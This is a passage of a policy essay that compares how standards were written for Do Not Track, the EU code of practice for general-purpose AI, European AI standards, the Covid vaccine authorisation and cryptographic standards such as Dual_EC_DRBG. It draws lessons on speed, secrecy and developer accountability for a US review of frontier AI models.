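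In August 2012 Microsoft decided to switch the signal on by default in its next browser. Advertisers had been willing to discuss a setting that only a few users would turn on, because most people never change a default. They now faced losing data on most users of the most popular browser. Every participant Tene and Hughes interviewed thought the decision had badly damaged the talks.

The chairs rejected the advertisers' proposal in July 2013, and the coalition left in September. In its resignation letter, the coalition accused co-chair Peter Swire of abandoning the W3C's procedure (Mastria, 2013). In reply, Swire (2013) pointed to months of work on the coalition's proposals and about 40 pages of written reasons for the decision. He thought the two sides were too far apart. His explanation seems closer to the truth, although Mayer, who was on the opposite side from the advertisers, had also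 quit and complained that there was no real process.

A clearer procedure might have ended the Do Not Track talks sooner, but it would not have given advertisers a reason to accept less data. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who helped develop Do Not Track, recalled that the prospect of federal legislation had led advertisers to negotiate. In Stanford CIS's *How the tragic death of Do Not Track ruined the web*, he adds that when no legislation followed, long negotiations helped the industry by making regulation look unnecessary.

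The W3C closed the group in January 2019 because too few companies had adopted the Do Not Track signal, according to Jia (2019). The final text, *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (Fielding and Singer, 2019), defines tracking but doesn't require a website that receives the signal to stop tracking.

Global Privacy Control, a very similar signal, also sends a "1" from the browser, but California now treats it as a legally binding request not to sell or share the user's personal data. *An Overview of the History, Laws, and Technology Behind Opt-out Preference Signals* (Zimmeck, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) lists five enforcement cases between 2022 and 2026, against companies including Sephora and Disney. California will require all web browsers to offer such a signal by 1 January 2027 (Mahoney, *California's Opt Me Out Act*, 2026).

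Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control offer about as close to a controlled comparison as exists on this subject, because the law changed while the technology barely did. Global Privacy Control is also less restrictive than many advocates wanted Do Not Track to be, since a company may still collect data for its own use. Some companies may be ignoring it, according to Consumer Reports research that Zimmeck and colleagues cite, but a regulator can now fine them for doing so.

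### The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union gave its AI negotiations a stronger legal basis. The AI Act sets duties for companies that provide general-purpose models, with extra safety and security duties for the most capable ones. It also provides for a code of practice explaining how companies can meet these duties. The duties would apply from 2 August 2025 with or without a code. If the code was late or inadequate, the European Commission could write common rules itself.

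The European Commission's AI Office convened the process. Nearly 1,000 people from AI developers, companies that build on their models, universities and civil society joined the opening meeting, according to the Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). They divided into four working groups, covering transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards and company governance.

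The AI Office appointed independent experts to chair the groups and write the text. By the end there were 13, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Participants could speak at meetings, answer polls and send written comments, but they didn't vote on the text. The process thus combined joint drafting with ordinary consultation. The chairs could settle an argument and move on, which the Do Not Track chairs had struggled to do.

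The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The European Commission counted 354 written submissions on the first draft. The final version appeared on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks late but before the duties began.

Some of the changes between drafts were large:

- **Discrimination.** The first draft listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that developers of the most capable models had to deal with. The third moved it to a list of risks they might consider. The final code names four risks that they must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights.
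- **Copyright.** The third draft asked companies to make reasonable efforts to find out whether datasets that others had collected from the web respected copyright owners' objections. The final code left this out.
- **Length.** The safety part went from 16 commitments in the third draft to ten in the final code, partly because the experts merged some of them.

The finished code has 40 measures, according to EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service. The code's safety chapter is a management-based standard, since each developer writes its own safety framework and decides what level of risk to accept. But the developer must send the AI Office the framework and a report on each new model, so it has to justify its choices to a regulator.

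#### Complaints from both sides

Developers had their own workshops with the chairs, under a rule that lets people repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it. Other participants received only high-level minutes, according to the European Commission. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two civil society groups that monitor lobbying, argued in April 2025 that this gave big technology companies privileged influence. The Commission's justification was that the code was mainly addressed to these companies. That is a good reason to meet them separately, but a weaker reason to publish so little about what they asked for.

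Others objected to the text. Reporters Without Borders left the process in March 2025 because the third draft did too little to protect access to reliable information. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested against making the assessment of some risks optional. After publication, a coalition of authors, publishers and other rights holders criticised the copyright chapter as far too weak.

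Companies also complained. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. Google signed but warned that the code could slow down AI in Europe and expose trade secrets. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

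Complaints from both sides don't prove that the code struck the right balance. The changes to its provisions on discrimination and copyright suggest that companies won some important arguments. But the code contains requirements that companies probably would not have volunteered together. For example, developers of the most capable models must use independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator.

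#### Signatures and enforcement

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 early signatories. The European Commission now lists 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI also signed, but only the safety chapter. Some of the companies no longer listed are small, so the change probably matters little for frontier safety. The list includes none of the leading Chinese developers. Two of the six White House Accord signatories, Meta and Nvidia, are also missing.

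Signing the code has practical benefits. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that the Commission will focus on checking whether signatories follow the code. Companies that don't sign, such as Meta, have the same duties under the AI Act but must show in some other way that they meet them.

In the year from August 2025, the AI Office would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith, according to the law firm Bristows. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models and order corrections, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) describes. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are only four months old, so it's too early to tell whether the code has made any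 model safer.

### The European standards committee

The AI Act has rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps decide who gets a loan. The technical details were supposed to come from harmonised standards, and a company that follows these standards is presumed to comply with the rules they cover. JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC that began work in 2021, is writing the standards.

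As at ISO, national standards bodies send the experts and cast the votes. European associations for consumers, workers and small businesses can take part but have no vote. In *Bias Baked In* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory identified 143 members of the committee and found that 55 per cent came from companies or consultancies and 9 per cent from civil society. Microsoft and IBM each had four people on the committee.

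The count has limits. Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, and it counted people rather than votes. An engineer from a large company may also be the person who best understands how to test a system. But 9 per cent of 143 is about 13 people, and the committee's five working groups each handle several long technical documents. Those 13 people would have found it hard to read all of these documents, let alone improve them.

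This is more serious for AI because the standards deal with fundamental rights. Harmonised standards traditionally cover things like the strength of a lift cable, but JTC 21 has to decide how a company should manage risks such as discrimination by a recruitment tool.

The committee has also been slow. In May 2023 the Commission asked for the standards by the end of April 2025. JTC 21 missed that date and a later one in August. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC approved shortcuts, including small drafting groups for the six most delayed texts and permission to skip the final vote on a draft that had already passed a public enquiry. They hoped to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. The shortcuts may have been necessary after the delays, but they meant that fewer people would draft the hardest texts.

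Companies argued that they couldn't prepare for the high-risk rules without the standards. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in parts of the AI Act. In November the Commission proposed a delay, citing the missing standards among its reasons. The EU then adopted the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that moved the main high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The package also moved the rules for AI built into regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

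The Commission could instead have adopted its own "common specifications", which the AI Act allows if the standards bodies don't deliver. Officials may not have had the time or expertise to do this, and businesses usually prefer standards they helped to write. Still, the delay sets a bad precedent. There is no good evidence that anyone on JTC 21 stalled on purpose, but a company that wanted to avoid the rules has now seen that late standards can postpone them by 16 months.

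It's unclear how many of the standards will meet the target of late 2026. The Commission also has to assess each finished standard before companies can rely on it, so the new deadline of December 2027 leaves less time than it appears to.

### Which designs produced usable results

The four processes differ in several ways at once.

| | Facial recognition talks | Do Not Track | EU code of practice | JTC 21 |
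|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convenor | An agency without enforcement powers | A technical standards body | The office that enforces the rules | Two private standards bodies, at the Commission's request |
| Who held the pen | Participants, and by the end two trade associations | Editors, with no authority to settle disputes | Independent experts | Committee members, many from companies |
| What would happen without a text | No new federal rule | No rule in the US | The duties would apply, and the Commission could write the details | In theory the Commission could write the details, but the EU delayed the duties |
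| Main cost of attending | Staff time and travel to Washington | Fees, travel and over 100 calls | Staff time, with meetings online | Years of staff time, and in some countries fees |
| Result | Weak advice, without the consumer groups | A signal that websites could ignore | A code that most leading Western developers signed | Late standards |

The EU code is the only one of the four that gave companies something specific to follow by the time they needed it. A legal duty with a fixed date probably helped most, because companies could not preserve the status quo by refusing to agree. JTC 21 shows that a legal duty isn't enough if participants can reasonably expect the date to be postponed.

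Independent drafters probably helped the EU code too. The code had all three things Tene and Hughes had recommended: an early draft, a chair or editor with the power to put decisions in writing, and the threat of formal rules if the talks failed. Independent drafting would have done less for the facial recognition talks. The NTIA itself wrote the document that became the basis of the mobile app code, and companies still mostly ignored it.

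Cheap online meetings let many more people attend but did not give them equal influence. A charity that could send one of 354 comments had much less access than a developer with its own workshop. Still, charities and academics could read each draft and object in public, which is more than they could do with the US federal framework.

Four cases are not enough to separate these effects. The EU code had a firm deadline, independent authors and a convenor with enforcement powers, so any of the three might explain most of the result. Developers also had a commercial reason to cooperate, since few of them want to lose the European market. The privacy talks are well known partly because they failed so publicly, and quieter successes may have attracted less research.

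The United States could copy the drafting process fairly easily, but it has no federal AI law that would take effect if the talks failed. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act could partly serve that purpose, much as Illinois law did for facial recognition, because developers might accept a stricter national standard in exchange for a single set of rules. If Congress overrode the state laws before such talks began, companies would have much less reason to make concessions. The Accord's signatories will be under even less pressure when they meet to set best practices, because no rule will take effect if they fail to agree.

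## Speed and secrecy as reasons to limit participation

The EU took about nine months to write its code of practice with nearly 1,000 participants, and rivals can overtake the most capable AI model in less time. Officials who want to consult few people, or nobody, can therefore argue that there isn't time for more. They can also argue that it isn't safe to show the public the text. An agency could accept either argument without the other, for instance by holding a short consultation on a public text.

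### The argument from speed

The argument for skipping consultation has three premises:

1. The capabilities of frontier models change within months.
2. Consulting outsiders takes longer than that.
3. The delay does more harm than the mistakes outsiders would catch.

Dave Gerry, who runs the security company Bugcrowd, complains in SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026) that attackers operate at "machine speed" and the government at "bureaucracy speed". Gerry was talking about cyber defence, but people make the same complaint about rule-making.

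AI capabilities can change within months. Less than four months after Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, government testers reported that an open model, Kimi K3, had fully broken into a simulated network on one occasion. A set of 40 intrusion tasks that was hard in spring could be too easy by autumn.

But much of a standard doesn't depend on the latest model. The rules for who runs the test, what the developer must report and what officials do after a bad result could stay the same for years. An agency could consult on those rules for months and still replace the 40 tasks whenever it needed to. The June executive order doesn't specify what officials should do if a review goes badly, and changes in the models since then haven't made that question harder to discuss.

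The time that consultation takes varies enormously.

| Process | Time taken | Who took part | Outcome | What took the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First US Covid vaccine authorisation, 2020 | 3 weeks | The FDA, the manufacturers, outside experts and 21 public speakers | Authorisation | Checking the trial data |
| Federal AI framework, 2026 | 60 days | Agencies and some developers | An unpublished voluntary framework | The president set the deadline |
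| Outside review of NIST's cryptography, 2014 | 3 months | Seven outside experts and a NIST advisory committee | Public recommendations | Briefings and reading |
| EU code of practice for AI, 2024–25 | 9 months | Nearly 1,000 people, with independent experts writing | A code that most leading Western developers signed | Three drafts and the comments on them |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, 2021–23 | 18 months | More than 240 organisations | A voluntary framework | Two full drafts and three workshops |
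| Facial recognition talks, 2014–16 | 28 months | Trade associations, and privacy groups until they left | Weak advice | A dispute over consent |
| European AI standards, since 2023 | Over 3½ years so far | Experts, mostly from companies and consultancies | Late standards | Long technical texts and missed deadlines |
| DES encryption standard, 1973–77 | About 4 years | IBM, the NSA and NIST's predecessor, with public comment near the end | A standard with a short key | Finding a usable design |
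| AES encryption standard, 1997–2001 | Nearly 5 years | Cryptographers from many countries | A standard still in use | Trying to break 15 designs |
| Do Not Track, 2011–19 | Over 7 years | Advertisers, browser makers and privacy advocates | A signal that websites could ignore | A dispute over what tracking meant |
| Banking standard for random numbers, 1998–2007 | 9 years | A closed committee, mostly NIST and NSA staff by the end | A standard with a suspected backdoor | Years of little progress |

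The banking group's process was the slowest and also one of the most closed. Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer who joined in 2003, describes it from the inside in *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*. The public couldn't see the group's documents, which made it hard to get comments from academics. Even with this secrecy, the group got very little done in its early years.

Most of the delay in the slow open processes came from disagreement or from technical work that a closed group would also have had to do. Advertisers and privacy advocates wanted incompatible things from Do Not Track. Leaving the advocates out would have saved years, but the advertisers would have gotten whatever they wanted.

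These cases differ too much to show how many weeks openness adds on average, but *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* (Kelsey, 2015) gives 30 to 90 days for a normal NIST comment period. Officials also need time to read and answer the comments. Fitting all this into the 60 days that the executive order allowed for the federal framework would have been difficult, so the second premise has some force there. But the White House chose that deadline, and the agencies met it four months ago. That is longer than NIST's longest normal comment period, so haste can't explain why they still haven't asked for comments.

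The third premise is the weakest in the case of the federal framework. Delaying the framework would not have kept any model off the market, because developers can release models without it. The government would still have had testing, since its testing centre had signed new agreements with developers in May. Mistakes in a standard, however, last until someone corrects them. For example, if the answers to 12 of the 40 tasks are online, every score is misleading until the agency finds out.

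In a pandemic, however, a delay of days could cost lives.

### The Covid vaccine meeting of December 2020

By early December 2020, Covid was killing more than 2,000 Americans a day. The FDA still held a public meeting of more than eight hours before it authorised the first vaccine. Dyer points out in *White House demands to know how UK approved vaccine before FDA* that the agency's rules required such a meeting only for full approval, not for emergency use.

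The preparation began two months earlier, on 6 October, when the FDA published *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2020), which explained the evidence it would expect from a manufacturer. Half the people in the main trial should have had at least two months of follow-up after their last dose, and the safety data should cover well over 3,000 vaccinated people. The FDA also expected to hold an open meeting of its vaccine advisory committee before authorising a vaccine.

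These criteria made an authorisation before the November election unlikely, and the White House had reportedly blocked them. *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House* (Mezher, 2020) reports that the FDA first released five pages of its advice in the papers for a committee meeting on 22 October, then published the full text hours later. The FDA's practice of publishing committee papers therefore gave it a way around political pressure. RAPS reported that at the meeting the committee's consumer representative, Sheldon Toubman, asked whether two months was "a little short", since the World Health Organization recommended three. People could argue about the criteria before any company had applied.

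The rest took three weeks:

- **20 November.** Pfizer and BioNTech applied. That evening the FDA announced a committee meeting for 10 December, according to Citeline's *US FDA’s COVID Whirlwind*.
- **Before the meeting.** The public could send written comments, and the committee would receive those that arrived by 4 December. The FDA's *Vaccines and Related Biological Products Advisory Committee December 10, 2020 Meeting Announcement* (2020) promised background papers at least two business days ahead.
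- **10 December.** The committee met online, with a free public webcast.
- **11 December.** The FDA authorised the vaccine for people aged 16 and over.

The main trial had found eight Covid cases among the vaccinated participants and 162 among a similar number who received a placebo. The FDA's *Summary Minutes 162nd Vaccines and Related Biological Products Advisory Committee* (2021) record an hour of statements from 21 members of the public. Committee members worried that the trial would lose its comparison group if people on the placebo now got the vaccine. They asked about two people in Britain who had severe allergic reactions, about pregnancy, and about the small number of severe Covid cases in the trial. Some thought there was too little evidence on 16- and 17-year-olds. Seventeen members voted yes on whether the benefits outweighed the risks, four voted no and one abstained.

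Critics thought three weeks was far too long. Britain had authorised the same vaccine on 2 December. Marty Makary, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, calculated that about 27,000 Americans would die while the application sat "on the shelf", according to The Pharma Letter's *FDA slammed for 'Operation Turtle Speed' over COVID-19 vaccine approval* (2020). The magazine *Reason* asked why the FDA hadn't moved the meeting forward when the data arrived early.

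An earlier meeting might have saved some lives, but far fewer than Makary's figure of 27,000, which includes everyone expected to die of Covid during the wait. Most of them were already infected or would not have been among the first to get a dose, and the vaccine takes about two weeks to start working. Dyer thought production would delay vaccinations more than approval would, and the first US delivery was planned for 15 December.

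The meeting probably accounted for only a small part of the three weeks. The FDA spent the time doing its own analysis of the raw trial data, and BioSpace's *Why is the FDA Taking So Long to Review a COVID-19 Vaccine?* explains that the committee's experts also needed to read the data. British regulators credited their speed to reviewing data as they came in, but the FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, said his agency did the same and examined them more closely.

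The meeting's effect is less clear. The FDA followed the vote and might well have made the same decision without it. Hahn argued that a hasty authorisation could damage trust and lead fewer people to accept the vaccine. This is plausible, but nobody can know whether fewer people would have accepted it without the December 2020 meeting.

### Whether AI review could be as fast

The FDA could move quickly because it had published its criteria, had a standing committee and released the data before the meeting. In reviews of frontier models, by contrast, the criteria are secret, the National AI Advisory Committee seems dormant, and in June officials reportedly told the government's testing centre, then called CAISI, to stop publishing its assessments.

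An agency could fix all three before the next dangerous model arrives. If it named a committee and published criteria now, a three-week public review would fit within the 30 days the executive order allows for each model. Committee members with security clearances could examine the most sensitive results in a closed session, just as the FDA's guidance allowed closed sessions for manufacturing secrets.

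Two other differences are harder to remove. Pfizer gave the FDA its raw data because it couldn't sell the vaccine without permission, but AI developers can refuse to share theirs. Everyone also agreed that a vaccine should prevent Covid, so the trial could count cases. There is no comparable count for the danger of an AI model, and a committee might spend much of its first few meetings arguing about how to measure it.

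### Interim rules and expiry dates

An agency that can't wait for comments can issue a rule now and take comments afterwards. In US law this is called an interim final rule, and it relies on the "good cause" exception to notice and comment.

The FDA did something similar with its October 2020 vaccine criteria, although these were non-binding guidance. The agency put them into effect immediately because it considered prior public participation "not feasible or appropriate", but people could comment at any time. The criteria would lapse at the end of the public health emergency. *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2021), issued in May, was already the third version. The vaccine's authorisation was also temporary, and the FDA could revoke it if the evidence changed.

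Suppose an agency published its 40-task cyberattack test this way, so that the test took effect immediately, was open for comment for 60 days and expired after a year. The researcher who found 12 of the solutions online could report them in the first week, and the agency could replace those tasks before many developers had used the test. When the test expired, the agency would have to justify renewing it.

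Public comments carry less weight after a rule is issued than before, because by then officials have committed themselves and companies may have spent money on complying. Agencies may also fail to respond. The Government Accountability Office looked at major rules on which agencies had invited comments only after issuing them, and found that the agencies never responded in about a third of cases. A deadline helps with this. US workplace safety law, for example, lets the Labor Department issue an emergency standard at once but requires it to adopt a permanent one within six months, using the emergency text as its proposal.

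Expiry dates also have risks. If a standard lapses while officials are busy, developers have no standard to follow, and a company that dislikes the rule may wait for it to expire. An agency can also renew a bad rule every year without much thought. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) suggests linking expiry to openness, so that Congress would again decide the federal review's future if the agencies running it repeatedly failed to report on their work. This seems better than a fixed date alone, because officials who wanted to keep the review would have a reason to publish.

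### The argument from secrecy

One argument for keeping an AI safety standard secret is that attackers could learn from a published test which abilities the government can detect, and developers could train their models to pass it. Another is that many of the people who know most about cyberattacks work for intelligence agencies and can't explain everything they know, so outsiders might criticise a test without understanding it.

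Cryptography, the science of protecting information with codes, is a good field for checking these claims. The NSA, which also leads the classified testing of AI models, has helped write public encryption standards since the 1970s, and in several cases outsiders have since learned what it did.

#### DES and AES

In 1973 NIST's predecessor, the National Bureau of Standards, asked for a way to encrypt unclassified government data. IBM submitted the design that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES). After the NSA worked on it with IBM, the design had different tables for scrambling data and a key of only 56 bits. Neither organisation explained how it had chosen the tables, and some critics suspected a hidden weakness.

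The critics were wrong about the tables. Around 1990 two Israeli cryptographers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published a powerful method of attack, and DES resisted it surprisingly well. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, an IBM designer, revealed that the company had known about the method since 1974, about 16 years before it was published, and had kept quiet after discussions with the NSA.

The critics were right that the key was too short, however. A 56-bit key has about 72 quadrillion possible values, and two Stanford researchers, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, warned in the 1970s that a $20 million machine could try them all within a day. According to a declassified NSA history, the agency had wanted a 48-bit key and compromised on 56. In 1998 the digital rights group EFF built a machine for under $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. Outsiders could spot this weakness early because the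 key length was public.

NIST began an open competition in 1997 to choose the replacement, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). Fifteen designs qualified, and the competing teams tried to break one another's entries in public. Two Belgians designed the winner, which NIST published as the standard in 2001. The open process still let the government use its secret knowledge. The NSA also studied the finalists, and it later approved AES for classified information.

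AES has lasted well. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an improved attack that Mythos Preview had found on a weakened version of AES. The attack covers only seven of the ten rounds of scrambling and still needs an impractical amount of data (The Hacker News, 2026).

The same project found a more serious flaw in HAWK, a digital signature scheme that had reached the third round of a newer NIST selection process. The model halved HAWK's effective key strength in 60 hours for about $100,000, according to The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*. Expert reviewers had missed the weakness for years, so open review isn't perfect. But HAWK wasn't yet a standard, and Anthropic could examine it because the design was public. If AI can find in days what reviewers missed for years, consultation may also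 become faster.

#### Dual_EC_DRBG

Encryption needs random numbers that an attacker can't predict. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four ways to generate them, including one from the NSA called Dual_EC_DRBG.

The generator uses two fixed points on a mathematical curve, P and Q, and a secret number, *s*. At each step it multiplies Q by *s* and outputs most of the result, then multiplies P by *s* to get its next secret number. Anyone who knows a number *a* such that P = *a*Q can take an output, guess the few missing bits to recover *s*Q, and multiply by *a* to get *s*P. That gives them the next secret number, and with it all the later outputs. Working out *a* from P and Q is practically impossible, but the NSA chose the two points and could have picked *a* first.

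Kelsey recalls that someone raised the possibility of a backdoor at a meeting of the closed banking group, where it "didn't seem like a real threat". At least one company had already built a product with the NSA's points, so the group kept them and let other users generate their own. As far as Kelsey knows, nobody did. The generator's output was also slightly biased. Kostyuk and Landau (2022) note in *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG* that the cryptographer Kristian Gjøsteen sent NIST a paper on this bias in March 2006, after the comment deadline but before the agency had finished editing. In 2007 two other researchers publicly described the possible backdoor.

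NIST left the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG in its standard until documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 suggested that the NSA had deliberately weakened encryption standards. NIST then told people to stop using it, asked for comments and removed it in April 2014.

Participation evidently isn't enough if officials can ignore it. Outsiders could see the draft and supplied evidence, but they didn't get an adequate answer or change the result. In his own account, Kelsey blames an insular editing committee that "ignored or minimized" outside feedback, as well as NIST's reliance on the NSA for expertise it lacked.

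The review that followed was quick and mostly open. Seven outside experts, including the MIT cryptographer Ron Rivest, examined NIST's records and wrote individual reports, which NIST published. According to *The NSA, NIST and the AMS*, a blog post on the review, the NSA seemed to have provided no information at all. In July 2014, about three months after the experts started, NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology issued its report, *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process*, which recommended more openness, more technical staff and open competitions where appropriate. The committee also insisted that NIST should be able to assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary.

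NIST promised to publish and publicly answer every comment, and to name the NSA whenever it contributed to a standard. Kostyuk and Landau find that NIST largely kept its international role, and they say approved cryptographic standards are rarely broken in large part because of public vetting.

The federal framework for AI reverses the 2014 recommendation about the NSA by letting the agency's director decide that a model is covered without consulting NIST. The NSA may be the right agency to judge a model's hacking ability. But it also has a use for undisclosed security flaws, and outsiders can't check whether that affects how it tests the models that find them.

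#### The elliptic-curve seeds

Secrecy can also cause trouble when there is nothing sinister to hide. In 2000 NIST published a set of elliptic curves, which many websites now use to prove their identity to browsers. Each curve comes from a "seed", a long starting number, and the NSA supplied the seeds without explaining where they came from. Some people suspected that the agency had tried seed after seed until it found a curve with a weakness only it knew about.

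Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) reported on 16 October that the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves came from an ordinary random number generator started with the time on a computer's clock. Until then, the best available story was that Jerry Solinas, an NSA mathematician, had made them from a joke sentence about giving "Bob and Jerry" a raise, and then forgotten the wording. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, rewrote the procedure and reproduced the seeds. The seed for the widely used P-256 curve dates from 16 August 1997.

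An agency that could choose only the time and one of a few candidates would have had far too few options to find a rare weak curve. The procedure produces about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and nobody knows why the rest are missing. Valsorda allowed for the missing seeds in the calculation and still ruled out the best-known theory of how the NSA could have rigged the curves.

Specialists had mostly trusted the curves anyway. But Valsorda thinks the speculation harmed confidence in good cryptography, and it lasted 26 years because nobody had published a few lines of code. Officials who choose a threshold for reviewing AI models may have ordinary reasons for it. If they don't write the reasons down, they might not be able to prove later that they weren't favouring a particular company.

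### Public thresholds with classified tests

The analogy with cryptography supports publishing an agency's testing rules, but not its test tasks. A good encryption method stays secure when everyone knows how it works, provided the key remains secret. A set of 40 intrusion tasks is more like the key, because it becomes useless once developers can train on it. The rules about which models need testing, what the test measures and what happens afterwards are more like the method, and outsiders can check them without seeing the tasks.

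Export controls already make a similar split. De Mooy explains that the government has long published thresholds, such as encryption key lengths and computer hardware speeds, while keeping its assessment methods classified. US rules still set an encryption threshold at keys longer than 56 bits, the length of a DES key. A company can look up the threshold and see whether the rules might apply to its product without learning what the NSA can break. De Mooy proposes the same for frontier models. A public screen would tell developers whether they face a review, and the review itself would use secret tests.

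Finding a number that works for AI is difficult. The usual candidate is the amount of computation used to train a model. President Biden's 2023 order set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and the EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵. Developers know this figure before training starts and can measure it fairly easily. But De Mooy lists several ways it can fail. Developers can plan a training run to stay just below the threshold, better methods can produce the same abilities with less computation, and cheap further training can make a finished model much more dangerous.

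Companies can adapt quickly to a published limit, as Nvidia did with chip export rules. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales of chips above certain speeds to China. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of an existing chip whose connections to other chips were slow enough to fall under the limit. The department tightened the rules a year later.

A threshold based on ability, such as "any model that completes 20 of the 40 tasks", would reflect the actual danger more closely. But a developer couldn't know in advance whether a model would reach it, and the score would depend on how much time and which tools the testers gave the model. Developers would also need some idea of what the secret tasks were like. The agency could publish a few retired tasks and let outside experts with security clearances check the rest.

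A threshold for single models may also fail to cover what several models can do together. De Mooy points out that risk increasingly comes from systems of agents that share tools and data. A developer could combine three models that each fall below the threshold into a system that would exceed it.

De Mooy would therefore use a number only to decide which models officials look at first, and would let the agency update it as the technology changes. Computer export limits also needed updating, and the government raised them repeatedly in the late 1990s as ordinary computers reached them. A full rulemaking would be too slow for a number that may need to change every few months, but an interim threshold with an expiry date and a 30-day comment period could probably keep up.

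## Whether a closed process weakens developers' responsibility

Publishing a threshold and taking comments on it would cost officials time and some freedom to change their minds. They could fairly ask what anyone would gain, since the company that trains a model and decides to release it is responsible for it regardless of who wrote the test. The federal framework's critics have given several reasons to doubt this. No single critic makes the whole argument, but together the reasons run roughly as follows:

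1. Outsiders can hold a developer answerable only if they know what it was supposed to do.
2. A closed process hides this from them.
3. A government review lets the developer point to official approval when a model causes harm.
4. A few large developers shape what the review demands.
5. So responsibility for safety moves away from developers.

### Whether outsiders need to know the standard

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) comes closest to making the point about answerability. In a post that Nolan quotes, it called the framework "the rulebook for ensuring they don't endanger the public" and added, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work."

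An obvious objection is that people often hold companies accountable without a known standard. The FTC demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI even though no federal safety standard for their models existed. In a negligence case, a court asks whether a company took reasonable care, regardless of what the rules required.

The FTC and the courts can force a company to hand over records, but journalists, hospitals and nonprofits can't, so they depend on comparing what a company did with what it was supposed to do. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking its safety plan because the plan was public. If a developer answers a question about the federal review by saying it followed the framework, the questioner can't challenge the answer. ARI is therefore right about most of the public, but less so about regulators and judges.

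Drafting a standard in private and keeping its text secret are separate problems, and the second weakens answerability more. Six companies and the White House settled the Accord in private, yet anyone can read it and see that it uses the word "should". An agency could instead hold a long public consultation and then classify the result. Closed drafting mainly makes mistakes more likely and leaves outsiders guessing about the reasons for a rule.

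The federal framework has both problems. De Mooy reported in August that about 100 organisations had early access to restricted models, with no published criteria for choosing the organisations. A hospital without access couldn't find out whether officials had rejected it or never considered it.

### What a developer can say after a review

Officially, a developer has no government approval to cite. The administration states in the June order that nothing in the review creates a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that this is no longer true in practice, and its best evidence is the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

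On 26 June, two weeks after the export controls on Anthropic's models, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and shared their names with the government. The company said officials had requested the limited launch. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" because OpenAI had planned to release the model to everyone that day. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given the company "the green light" for a broad launch.

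Suppose GPT-5.6 had then helped an attacker shut down a hospital's network. OpenAI could have truthfully told reporters that officials knew what the model could do, had asked for a slower launch and had then agreed to the full one. Boeing gave journalists a similar answer about MCAS. OpenAI's answer wouldn't block a lawsuit, but it might persuade a jury or a congressional committee, and outsiders couldn't check what the officials had looked at. De Mooy points out that government incentives can let companies say their models "successfully completed the 30-day security review".

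The Center for American Progress doesn't conclude from this that developers escape responsibility. It is mainly worried about the president's power. For example, the administration could secretly make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. The Center accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

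Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute also sees a de facto licence, but he is worried about developers having too little freedom, which is nearly the opposite of ARI's concern. He told Nolan's readers that the result looked set to be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's approach.

If these two critics are right about how the review works, officials now bear some of the developers' duty, because they share the decision about when to release a model. If the administration is right that developers can ignore the review, developers still bear all of it. The GPT-5.6 launch makes the critics' description more convincing, but it is a single case and came just after the government had pushed a competitor's models off the market, so it may not be typical.

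### Whether large developers shaped the review

The evidence on this question is weaker. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google reportedly commented on a draft of the framework, but nobody has shown what their comments changed. The exemption for open models helps some of these companies' rivals, and the NSA controls the classified tests.

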